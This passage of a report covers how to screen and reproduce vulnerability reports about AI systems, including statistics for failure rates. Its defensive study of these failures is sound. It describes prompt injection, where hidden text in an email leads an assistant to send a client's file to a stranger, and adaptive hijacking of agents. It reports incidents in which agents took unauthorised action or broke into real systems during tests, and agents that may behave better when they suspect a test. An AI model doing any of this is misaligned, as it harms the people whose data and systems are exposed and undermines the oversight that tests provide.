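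Running two such screens in a row leaves a pile that is about 94% valid, but loses 19 of the 100 real findings. These figures assume the screens make unrelated mistakes. Two language models with similar training may well fail on the same reports, in which case the second screen adds little.

Whether losing ten findings is acceptable depends on how many reports the team can review. If it can review all 600, at an hour each, the screen saves 460 hours and loses ten findings, or 46 hours saved per finding lost. Saving 46 hours does not justify missing a serious flaw. If the team only has time for 200 reports and picks them at random, it will find about 33 of the valid ones and miss the rest without ever recording them as rejected. With the screen, it can review all 140 reports that pass, find 90 valid ones, and use the remaining time to check some of the discards.

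### What programmes did in 2026

The most direct response was to demand proof. Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack can happen), and at the very least a numbered list of steps. It pays nothing for theoretical issues or for issues that AI found and nobody validated. If a researcher keeps sending such reports, Apple may stop processing them for 180 days, and more than two pauses can lead to permanent removal.

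For some kinds of attack, Apple also provides "target flags", markers that a researcher can capture only by getting past a particular protection. If a paused researcher captures a flag, Apple may still process their report. The random code in the Harbour reporter's invented client file works on the same principle, and an AI developer could plant such codes in test accounts itself.

Google has twice tightened its bug bounty programme for open-source software, according to HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát*, a Hungarian news report. The programme is separate from the one for Google's AI products. In March, Google described growing problems with reports of weaknesses in code that no attack could reach and reports of real bugs that didn't affect security. It required fuller proof for some classes of project and stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in others.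 It then stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities from 1 October until early 2027, because automated submissions had jumped and the great majority were invalid.

Requiring a working demonstration screens out most theoretical claims and shifts the work of testing back to the reporter. It is less effective against mere bugs, which often come with excellent demonstrations, as the November batch at curl did. For AI systems, requiring *reliable* reproduction would also exclude a true failure that occurs once in fifty runs, so it would be fairer to require a log of every attempt.

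Reputation systems prioritize reports from people whose earlier reports were valid, or accept reports only from them. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a recipient closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this worried only experienced users, since a newcomer could open another account the following week. Most of curl's reports also come from people who have never sent the project anything before, so curl has no reputation to judge them by. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee to submit a report, but thought it a hostile step for an open project.

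Automated triage, in which software sorts or rejects reports before a person reads them, is spreading, but there is very little published evidence of how often it makes mistakes. Apple, which relied mainly on people to check reports, has turned to AI to help sort them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), which gives no error rate. *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, the slides for Stenberg's February talk (Stenberg, 2026), lists AI analysers that dismiss valid reports among the technology's drawbacks but gives no figures.

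The nearest thing to a measurement comes from AI tools assessing their own findings. In May someone scanned curl with Anthropic's model Mythos, which labelled five findings "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's team agreed with one of them. Three described limits that the documentation already explained, and the fifth was just a bug. Of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings, 41 were real problems, but it called every one of them a vulnerability when only five were. Both samples are small and come from a single, unusually well-tested program. They still suggest dividing the work so that a machine confirms that a function exists or that a demonstration runs, and a person decides whether the result matters. Models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful also make errors, which a programme has to measure separately.

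### Apple's cap and the flaw that had to wait

In June 2026, Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once and added a 30-day cooling-off period. Apple confirmed the changes to the *Financial Times*, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit.

The cap soon blocked a serious report. Bynario, an Italian security start-up, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 potential flaws in Apple's macOS in three weeks. One of them, in the Screen Sharing feature, could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, gives its estimated black-market value as $100,000 to $200,000. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five more in 2026 when it reached the limit and could not submit this one. Apple later approached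 Bynario and fixed the flaw on 27 July, according to TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*. The cap began in June, so the wait and the repair together took at most eight weeks.

The case is a strong argument against limits on volume but a much weaker one against requiring proof. A cap applies before anyone has to look at the evidence, so it treats a company reporting 50 real flaws the same as a person reporting 50 invented ones. Apple could reduce the risk of turning away real reports by accepting any report with a captured flag regardless of the cap, as it already does for researchers it has paused.

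Casey Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's triage queues, objects to such restrictions more broadly. Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that following up a false report takes an hour, while dismissing a true one means losing both the flaw and the goodwill of the researcher, who learns not to bother next time. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. Ellis accepts limits on newcomers and on AI-assisted reports as a way to gain time, but would rather give researchers better training and tools.

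Ellis also acknowledges that an open reporting channel creates extra work, and cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Reports there had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem did not exist. Even at the lower rate, dismissing these reports would take at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about fifteen engineers. Few organisations that receive reports about AI systems could spare that many, so most will need some kind of screening.

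A programme can check whether its screen is discarding valid reports by fully reviewing a random sample of the discards. In the example of 600 reports, a tenth of the discards is 46 reports, of which on average only one would be valid. One such sample is too small to estimate the screen's error rate reliably, so the programme has to combine samples taken over months. Newcomers' reports should make up a larger share of the sample, because a screen that relies on reputation or polished presentation is most likely to misjudge them.

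## Rerunning a failure in a system that varies and changes

A Harbour report that passes the screen goes to someone who tries to reproduce the failure. Suppose the triager restores the test mailbox, sends the reporter's exact sentence, and watches the assistant tidy the inbox without sending a file to anyone. The reporter counted the same outcome in 11 of 20 runs, so it is more likely than not even if the report is accurate. If the assistant had sent the file, the triager would know only that the failure can occur in that mailbox, on that version, at that time. What a rerun proves depends on which conditions the tester kept the same.

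### Four levels of reproduction

| Level | What the tester does | What a success proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | Sends the same input in the same account, with the same version and settings | The failure was not a single accident | Whether something peculiar to that account causes it |
| Fresh rerun | Sends the same input in a new session or from a new account | The failure does not depend on earlier conversations, stored memory or account settings | Whether the reporter left out a step |
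| Independent rerun | Belongs to another team and works only from the written report | The report is complete, and nobody has to take the reporter's word | Whether the failure is limited to this one input |
| Varied rerun | Changes the wording, files or targets to match the general claim | The weakness extends beyond the original example | How often it occurs, and how much harm it could do |

The claim determines which level a reviewer needs. "Harbour can send a client's file to a stranger" needs an independent rerun at most. "Any outsider can make Harbour send out files" is a claim about a whole class of emails, so a hundred successful reruns with the reporter's one email would not establish it. The tester has to write new emails with different hidden text and different files, and settle on the set before seeing any results. Varied inputs also matter after a repair, because a developer who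 tests only the original email cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or a filter just blocks that email.

An independent rerun proves less when the reporter helps with it. Microsoft reproduced Permiso's Copilot attack after Permiso supplied extra test cases on a call. The reproduction is good evidence that the attack was real, but weaker evidence that the written report was complete.

Sometimes the levels give different results. If the failure recurs in the reporter's account but never in a new one, the old account probably has something the new one lacks, such as a saved memory or a trial feature. The triager should check for such differences before rejecting the report.

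### Why the same input gives different results

*Random sampling* is the most familiar reason a rerun can give a different result. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, usually after discarding the least likely. Each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a different draw in the first few words can turn a refusal into an answer.

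At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. In theory this removes chance, but *numerical differences* remain. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

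The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding loses the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, which no user can see. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference in rounding decides which one the model picks.

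Graphics chips run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Engineers had often blamed this for the varying answers, but Thinking Machines found the explanation incomplete, since the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. The researchers rewrote three kinds of operation so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

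Only someone who runs the model can apply this fix, so it helps developers and people who test downloadable models, but not outsiders who test a hosted assistant. It is most useful for finding a cause, because any change in the output must then come from something the tester changed. It doesn't help measure a failure rate, because 1,000 identical reruns contain no more information than one. A product that normally runs at a higher temperature may fail in a fifth of its conversations even though its most probable answer is harmless. The experiment also doesn't show how often rounding turns a safe answer into a harmful one, since it used one innocuous question and both birthplaces are correct. A reviewer should therefore check whether the failure recurred and ignore differences in wording.

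*Silent updates* change the system between the report and the rerun. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce even a well-written report with a clear video. One reason was that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, can differ between products and over time. A failure may disappear and later return, so its absence from a rerun after an update is weak evidence of a permanent repair. If an API offers dated versions of a model, the tester should request the dated version instead of whatever is newest.

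*Routing* sends requests under one product name to different models or groups of servers, and users may not know which model answered. Google's staff found that even closely related models can respond differently in ways that are hard to spot. In June 2026, AI researchers objected to a policy in the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, under which some requests about advanced AI development would silently go to a less capable model (Fortune, 2026). The document's own phrase, "limit effectiveness" (quoted in Willison, 2026), could cover more than a change of model. Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026). Testers who see the switch know that the run did not test Fable 5; otherwise, they might record a failed reproduction.

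*Hidden instructions* can change while the model stays the same, as Grok's did in May 2025. The developer can look up the instructions that were in use at the time of the report and rerun the failure with them. An outsider can at best compare the product with the bare API. A difference between the two suggests that the product's instructions, filters or tools are involved, but doesn't show which.

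*Stored memory* can affect a rerun too. A reporter who tried nine versions of a request may have left traces in memory that helped the tenth succeed, and a new account would not have those traces. The tester's own runs can affect one another in the same way, so the tester should clear the memory or restore the same saved copy before each run.

*Separate safety filters*, often called classifiers, are programs that check inputs and outputs and block forbidden material independently of the model. If a filter blocks the rerun, the tester learns that users are protected from that input today, but not whether the model would still comply. A developer can run a reported failure with the filter on to see whether customers are exposed, then with it off to see whether the model still has the weakness. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security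 Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switched off the filters against cyberattacks to measure what OpenAI's model attempted without them.

### True reports that Anthropic could not at first reproduce

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August. It then found three separate faults that overlapped in time (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*).

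| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

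The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A public notice from Anthropic, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, referred to "a small percentage" of requests. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A fault that affects few requests can still affect many users, because each user sends many requests.

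The routing was also "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too, so one user could see the fault repeatedly while a colleague never saw it. A tester would have learned much more from a hundred new conversations than from a hundred follow-ups in one conversation, which would have added little to the first message. The access channel mattered even more. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of requests misrouted never rose above 0.18%. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or four requests in a million, so even a careful reviewer testing there would almost certainly have found nothing.

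Engineers found the compiler fault particularly hard to isolate. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the deeper compiler fault.

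Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5, received reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three models. This was reasonable, since undoing a change is easy and a developer does not have to verify a report before acting on it. The record should still distinguish these three levels of certainty. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status log from the time, lists Opus 3 as affected, but in the later postmortem Anthropic says only that it could have been.

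Anthropic's internal tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores, which were already noisy, barely reflected the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked the examples they needed. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic also denied ever lowering quality because of demand. If that is true, users who suspected it of doing so had correctly noticed that the answers had got worse but were mistaken about the cause.

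A similar episode followed in 2026. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces them to three changes. The first came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April. A tester who had set the level to high by hand would not have seen this problem.

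The second change, on 26 March, contained a fault. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Rerunning the task in a new session would not have reproduced the problem. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the external version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

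The third change was a hidden instruction, added on 16 April, that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who accused Anthropic of having "gaslit" its customers. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check the shares or dates against its logs. Still, a developer has little reason to invent this many failures of its own testing.

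### A rerun procedure

These cases suggest an order of work, shown here for Harbour.

1. Freeze what can be frozen. The tester fixes the app version, account, settings and memory, saves the system instructions, and restores the mailbox from the same copy before each run. Nobody outside the company can freeze batching or routing, so the tester records the exact time of each run instead.
2. Rerun exactly. The tester pastes the reporter's sentence and uses the original files. Correcting a typo or converting a document may remove the cause.
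3. Include control inputs. The main control is the same mailbox without the hidden text. If the file still goes out at the same rate, the hidden text is not the cause. A second control is an input that already fails reliably in the real product. If it works normally in the test, the test setup probably differs from the product.
4. Change one factor at a time, such as the account, the memory setting or the access channel, and return to the original conditions between changes.
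5. Log every run, following the same rules as for the reporter's attempts.

The tester should alternate runs of the reported input with runs of the control. If all the reported-input runs take place in the morning and all the control runs in the afternoon, a midday update to the system could account for any difference in the results.

Suppose Harbour's triager gets these results:

| Condition | File sent |
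|---|---|
| Exact rerun | 6 of 20 runs |
| Hidden text removed | 0 of 20 |
| New account | 8 of 20 |
| Memory switched on | 7 of 20 |
| Website instead of Windows app | 0 of 20 |

The failure appears to depend on the hidden text but not on the reporter's account. The website seems to have a protection that the Windows app lacks, perhaps a filter or a different set of instructions, and the developer should find out which. The small differences between six, seven and eight may well be due to chance. Judging that properly and choosing the number of runs both depend on the failure rate.

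Testing factors separately can miss causes that produce a failure only in combination. Anthropic's word limit caused problems in combination with other changes to the instructions, and the company's old workaround hid the compiler fault for months. If the tester starts from a clean setup and tests each of the reporter's conditions separately, a failure that needs two of them will never appear. It is safer to start from the full set of conditions under which the failure occurs and remove one at a time.

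### Rebuilding an agent's environment or restarting from a saved point

An agent may fail after hundreds of steps. One way to reproduce the failure is to rebuild the whole environment, with its files, accounts and tools, and run the task from the beginning. This tests the full chain of events and gives a failure rate for the whole task. The rerun won't match the original exactly, because outside websites have changed and other people's replies will differ. This method is also expensive, since many runs may never reach the situation in which the failure occurred.

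AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5. The other models combined had one failure in 79 runs, so a team that rebuilt the environment exactly but used a different model might easily have found nothing.

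The tester must also make sure that a rebuilt environment is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

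The other approach is to load the transcript up to just before the failure and let the agent continue from there, as many times as needed. AISI used a version of this to investigate its own incident. Restarting takes less compute than a full run and concentrates on the decision that matters, but it doesn't measure how often the agent gets that far. If the agent reaches the critical point in 4% of full runs and then fails in half of the restarts, the failure rate for the whole task is 2%. Reporting only the 50% would overstate that rate by a factor of 25.

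A restart also needs tool results for whatever the agent does next, and the original mailbox or website may no longer exist. Another model can invent the results, but the agent may notice. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened in separate tests with fully simulated tools. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its written reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Noticing could raise the failure rate if the agent treats its surroundings as unreal and takes risks it would otherwise avoid, or lower it if the agent suspects a test of its conduct and behaves better than usual.

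Saved transcripts may also lack the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code's idle-session fault removed this reasoning, which caused forgetfulness and odd tool choices. A restart without the reasoning could therefore create a failure that the original agent would not have had. When the stakes justify the effort, the tester can rebuild the environment for a few dozen runs to estimate how often the failure occurs, and use restarts to study why.

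### When the original model has been patched or withdrawn

Good records can establish that a failure happened even if nobody can run the model again. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and it found the fourth break-in among them. That transcript was enough to establish what an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done in January.

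Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The evidence for those four incidents is stronger than the evidence that there were no more, because the wider search could have missed something, as the first search did. Records also cannot show what the old version would have done with a different input.

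A developer that has kept the old model can rerun the report privately, but it also needs the software and settings that were in use around the model. All six problems in Anthropic's two episodes lay there, so an archived copy of the model alone would have shown none of them. Because a failure can depend on such conditions, a developer should run the reported input and the control on the unrepaired system before repairing it. Running both again after the repair can show whether the failure stopped and whether ordinary requests still work. Without the first set of runs, finding no failure after the repair may mean only that the tester never recreated the conditions that caused it.

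Outsiders can usually test only the successor model. If the failure occurs there too, the weakness exists in the current system and the original report becomes more believable. If it doesn't, the result is weak evidence about the old model, because related models can respond very differently. The accurate verdict is then "not reproduced", recorded with the version, dates, access channel and number of runs. The reporter's original evidence should stay on file in case the failure returns.

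## How many runs it takes to confirm or reject a report

Harbour's triager saw the file go out in 6 of 20 exact reruns, so the failure is real, but how often it happens is still uncertain. Reviewers have a harder problem when no rerun shows the failure, because they can't tell a rare failure from a false report, as Brown and Jaycox described at Google. They can calculate how many reruns to do, but more reruns won't help if the test set-up leaves out the cause. To check the set-up, they can run the control described earlier, an input that reliably fails in the real product.

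### When every run comes out clean

Suppose the failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. One run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs in a row come out clean with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 100 clean runs in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester who stops after 100 runs will therefore miss more than a third of such failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 299 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%.

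| True failure rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Which row of the table a tester should use depends on the claim. Harbour's reporter counted 7 failures in 20 runs, which makes a true failure rate below about 18% unlikely, as the next part shows. Sixteen clean runs would therefore be good evidence against the report as written, or a sign that the tester's conditions differ from the reporter's. If a reporter describes one failure and gives no count, the recipient has to decide what failure rate would be worth finding.

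The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a series of clean runs. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is about 15% after 20 clean runs, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300, and more runs lower it further but never to zero.

A series of runs without a failure should also lower a reviewer's confidence in a report by less than most people expect. Suppose a reviewer thinks the report is equally likely to describe a real failure that occurs in 1% of runs or no real failure. After 100 runs without a failure, the chance that the failure is real has fallen only from 50% to 27%. After 299, it is about 5%.

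### How precise a measured rate is

Seven failures in ten runs is a rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 40% to 89%. That range is a 95% *confidence interval*, which comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time over many uses. The method here is the Wilson interval. If *r* is the measured rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

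[ *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 failures in 10 runs | 40–89% |
| 14 in 20 | 48–85% |
| 35 in 50 | 56–81% |
| 70 in 100 | 60–78% |

Ten more runs take little work and, if the failure rate stays the same, narrow the range from about 50 percentage points to 37. But even 14 failures in 20 runs don't quite establish that the assistant fails more often than not. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many runs.

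Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the results following a bell curve. It can give absurd answers in small tests. For 9 failures in 10 runs, the interval reaches 109%, and for 0 in 20 it has no width, which would mean that the failure never happens. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 results, where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 results, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer results they contained it less often. They recommend either Wilson's method or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For 7 failures in 10 runs, the Bayesian range is 39–89%, almost the same as Wilson's.

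For Harbour, the reporter's 7 in 20 gives an interval of 18–57%, and the triager's 6 in 20 gives 15–52%. The two counts agree well, but neither rules out a true rate of 50%, which matters if a programme uses 50% as its threshold.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) sets a threshold for agent hijacking, which must recur at least half the time. ITPro repeats the threshold and adds that issues must be consistently reproducible. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor ITPro gives a number of runs, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* doesn't either.

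Without that number, the result of applying the rule depends heavily on chance. Suppose a reviewer accepts a report when at least half of a fixed number of runs fail. The table gives the chance of acceptance.

| True failure rate | 5 or more of 10 | 10 or more of 20 | 50 or more of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |

With ten runs, the reviewer accepts a flaw that falls short of the rule's threshold more than a third of the time, and rejects one that comfortably meets it about 17% of the time. A hundred runs nearly eliminate both errors. For a flaw exactly at the threshold, the chance of acceptance stays close to 50% however many runs the reviewer does.

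A programme could use its runs more efficiently by testing in two stages. The reviewer runs the input 20 times, accepts the report at 14 or more failures, rejects it at 6 or fewer, and does another 80 runs only if the result falls in between. At the first stage, a flaw with a true rate of 40% has less than a 1% chance of being accepted, and one with a true rate of 60% has less than a 1% chance of being rejected. Under the 50% rule, Harbour's triager would reject the report after 20 runs, even though the failure is clearly real.

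OpenAI keeps discretion over rewards, according to SecurityWeek, so its reviewers may be lenient with reports that fall just short. A reporter still can't tell in advance whether 9 failures in 20 runs will qualify.

### How choosing and stopping distort a count

All these calculations assume that nobody chose the runs after seeing the results. Reporters nearly always do this to some extent, usually in good faith, because finding a weakness means trying many inputs and keeping the one that works best.

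If a reporter tests 200 versions of a malicious email ten times each, and every version has a true failure rate of 20%, at least one version will almost certainly (99.9%) fail five or more times, and there is a 72% chance that one will fail six or more times. The reporter then sends the worst version with a truthful log of its ten runs, and it appears to meet OpenAI's threshold. In ten fresh runs, that email would have only about a 3% chance of failing five or more times. Real inputs have different true failure rates, and the worst of 200 is probably worse than average, but the failure count used to select it will still tend to overstate its rate. Reviewers can avoid this error by using the reporter's runs to choose which input to test and fresh runs to estimate how often it fails.

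Fresh tests can also confirm that a high rate is real. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes attacks on an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers developed new attacks on a random subset of simulated office tasks, then measured them on tasks they had held back. On those tasks, the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The testers had not tuned the attacks to the held-back tasks, so such tuning cannot explain the result.

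The definition of an attempt can change a success rate just as much. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Entrants could try attacks, look at the agent's responses, and submit only the promising ones for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. A report that counts only selected attempts can therefore show a success rate four times as high as one that counts them all.

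*Stopping rules* cause a similar problem. Suppose a flaw has a true rate of 40%, and its reporter checks the running count after each run and stops as soon as at least half have failed. With no limit on the number of runs, the reporter has an 80% chance of reaching that point. In half of those cases, the reporter stops after the first run and reports "1 out of 1". If the programme requires at least ten runs but lets the reporter choose when to stop after that, the chance is still 53%. If the reporter must stop at exactly ten, it drops to 37%. The logs in all these examples are complete and accurate, so a reviewer has to ask how the reporter decided when to stop to catch the problem.

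Stopping at the first failure saves many runs and is fine when the question is only whether the failure can occur, but it is a bad way to measure a rate. If a tester divides one failure by the number of runs it took, a flaw that causes failures in 10% of runs will have an estimated rate of 26% on average.

### Comparing with a control

A failure rate is weak evidence about the cause until the tester knows how often the failure occurs without the suspected cause. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini agent carried out a planted instruction in 12 of 20 trials (interval 39–78%) when the instruction came in the result of its first tool call. In the control trials, which had no planted instruction, it took the attacker's action in 0 of 20 (interval 0–16%). These intervals are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.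 When the instruction came in the third tool result, the agent carried it out in 2 of 20 trials, and the interval of 3–30% overlaps the control's.

Overlap is only a rough guide. Fisher's exact test is more direct. Given the total number of failures, it calculates how often chance alone would split them at least this unevenly between the two groups. Harbour sent the file in 6 of 20 runs with the hidden text and 0 of 20 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time, so the hidden text very probably matters. The new account had 8 failures and the original account had 6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 74% of the time, so the triager has no reason to think the account makes a difference.

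If the reported input and the control are each run 20 times and the control never fails, the reported input has to fail at least five times for Fisher's test to give a p-value below the customary 5%. Bowyer and colleagues caution that this test is too strict with small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. For Harbour's 6 failures against 0, that method gives a 99.6% probability that the hidden text raises the failure rate.

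Both sides of a comparison also need the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of two jailbreak techniques reversed when the number of attempts changed. One technique reworded requests and could generate up to 25 responses, with the final one chosen from five. The other used fictional scenarios and had one response. The rewording technique won by 32 percentage points. When each could generate at most five responses, it lost by 50 points. The experiment also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording technique could make, so the response limit may not account for the whole reversal.

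### When runs are not independent

The formulas can greatly overestimate how much information a hundred runs provide when the runs share a session. For example, a fault similar to Anthropic's sticky routing error might affect one session in a hundred and spoil every answer in that session. A hundred runs would have a 63% chance of revealing it if each run used a new session, but only a 1% chance if they all used the same one.

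Varied inputs create the same difficulty. Suppose a Harbour tester writes ten different malicious emails, runs each ten times, and counts 30 failures. If the runs were independent, the interval would be 22–40%. Now suppose three of the emails caused a failure every time and the other seven never did. For estimating what share of such emails work, the tester has ten results, not a hundred, and the interval for 3 in 10 is 11–60%. The practical meaning also changes, because an attacker who finds one of the three bad emails succeeds every time. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on results grouped this way. In small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width.

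It helps to decide beforehand whether the claim concerns these ten emails or all emails like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for benchmarks, where a score on a fixed set of questions needs a different calculation from a score meant to hold for similar questions. It also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tests, but on one test they answered each question more consistently and varied more from question to question. A reviewer can only see this difference if the log lists results by input. Repeating the test on one email improves the estimate for that email, but the reviewer has to test new emails to learn about others.

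### How success grows with repeated attempts

A user may never notice a failure that occurs once in a hundred tries, but an attacker can keep trying until it occurs. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2, an old open model, with 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, a judge model found no failures. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one failure for half of the requests. If all 50 requests had the same failure rate, a rate of 0.7% per answer would explain that result, and a test with one answer per request would find no failures about 71% of the time. Some of the apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate over a hundred answers and need a separate correction.

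More recent agents show the same growth when attackers revise their attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed planted instruction and then with up to 64 attempts that changed in response to the agent.

| Agent's model | Fixed instruction | Up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Five other models | 0.59–4.00% | 78.81–95.41% |

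A fixed instruction hijacked GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tries and Sonnet 5 in 2.05%, but an attacker who adapted hijacked GPT-5.5 on twice as many tasks as Sonnet 5. The formula for independent runs would not have predicted this reversal, because it gives GPT-5.5 a 27% chance of being hijacked at least once in 64 tries and Sonnet 5 a 73% chance. A low success rate for the reporter's exact input is therefore weak evidence that the underlying weakness is hard to exploit.

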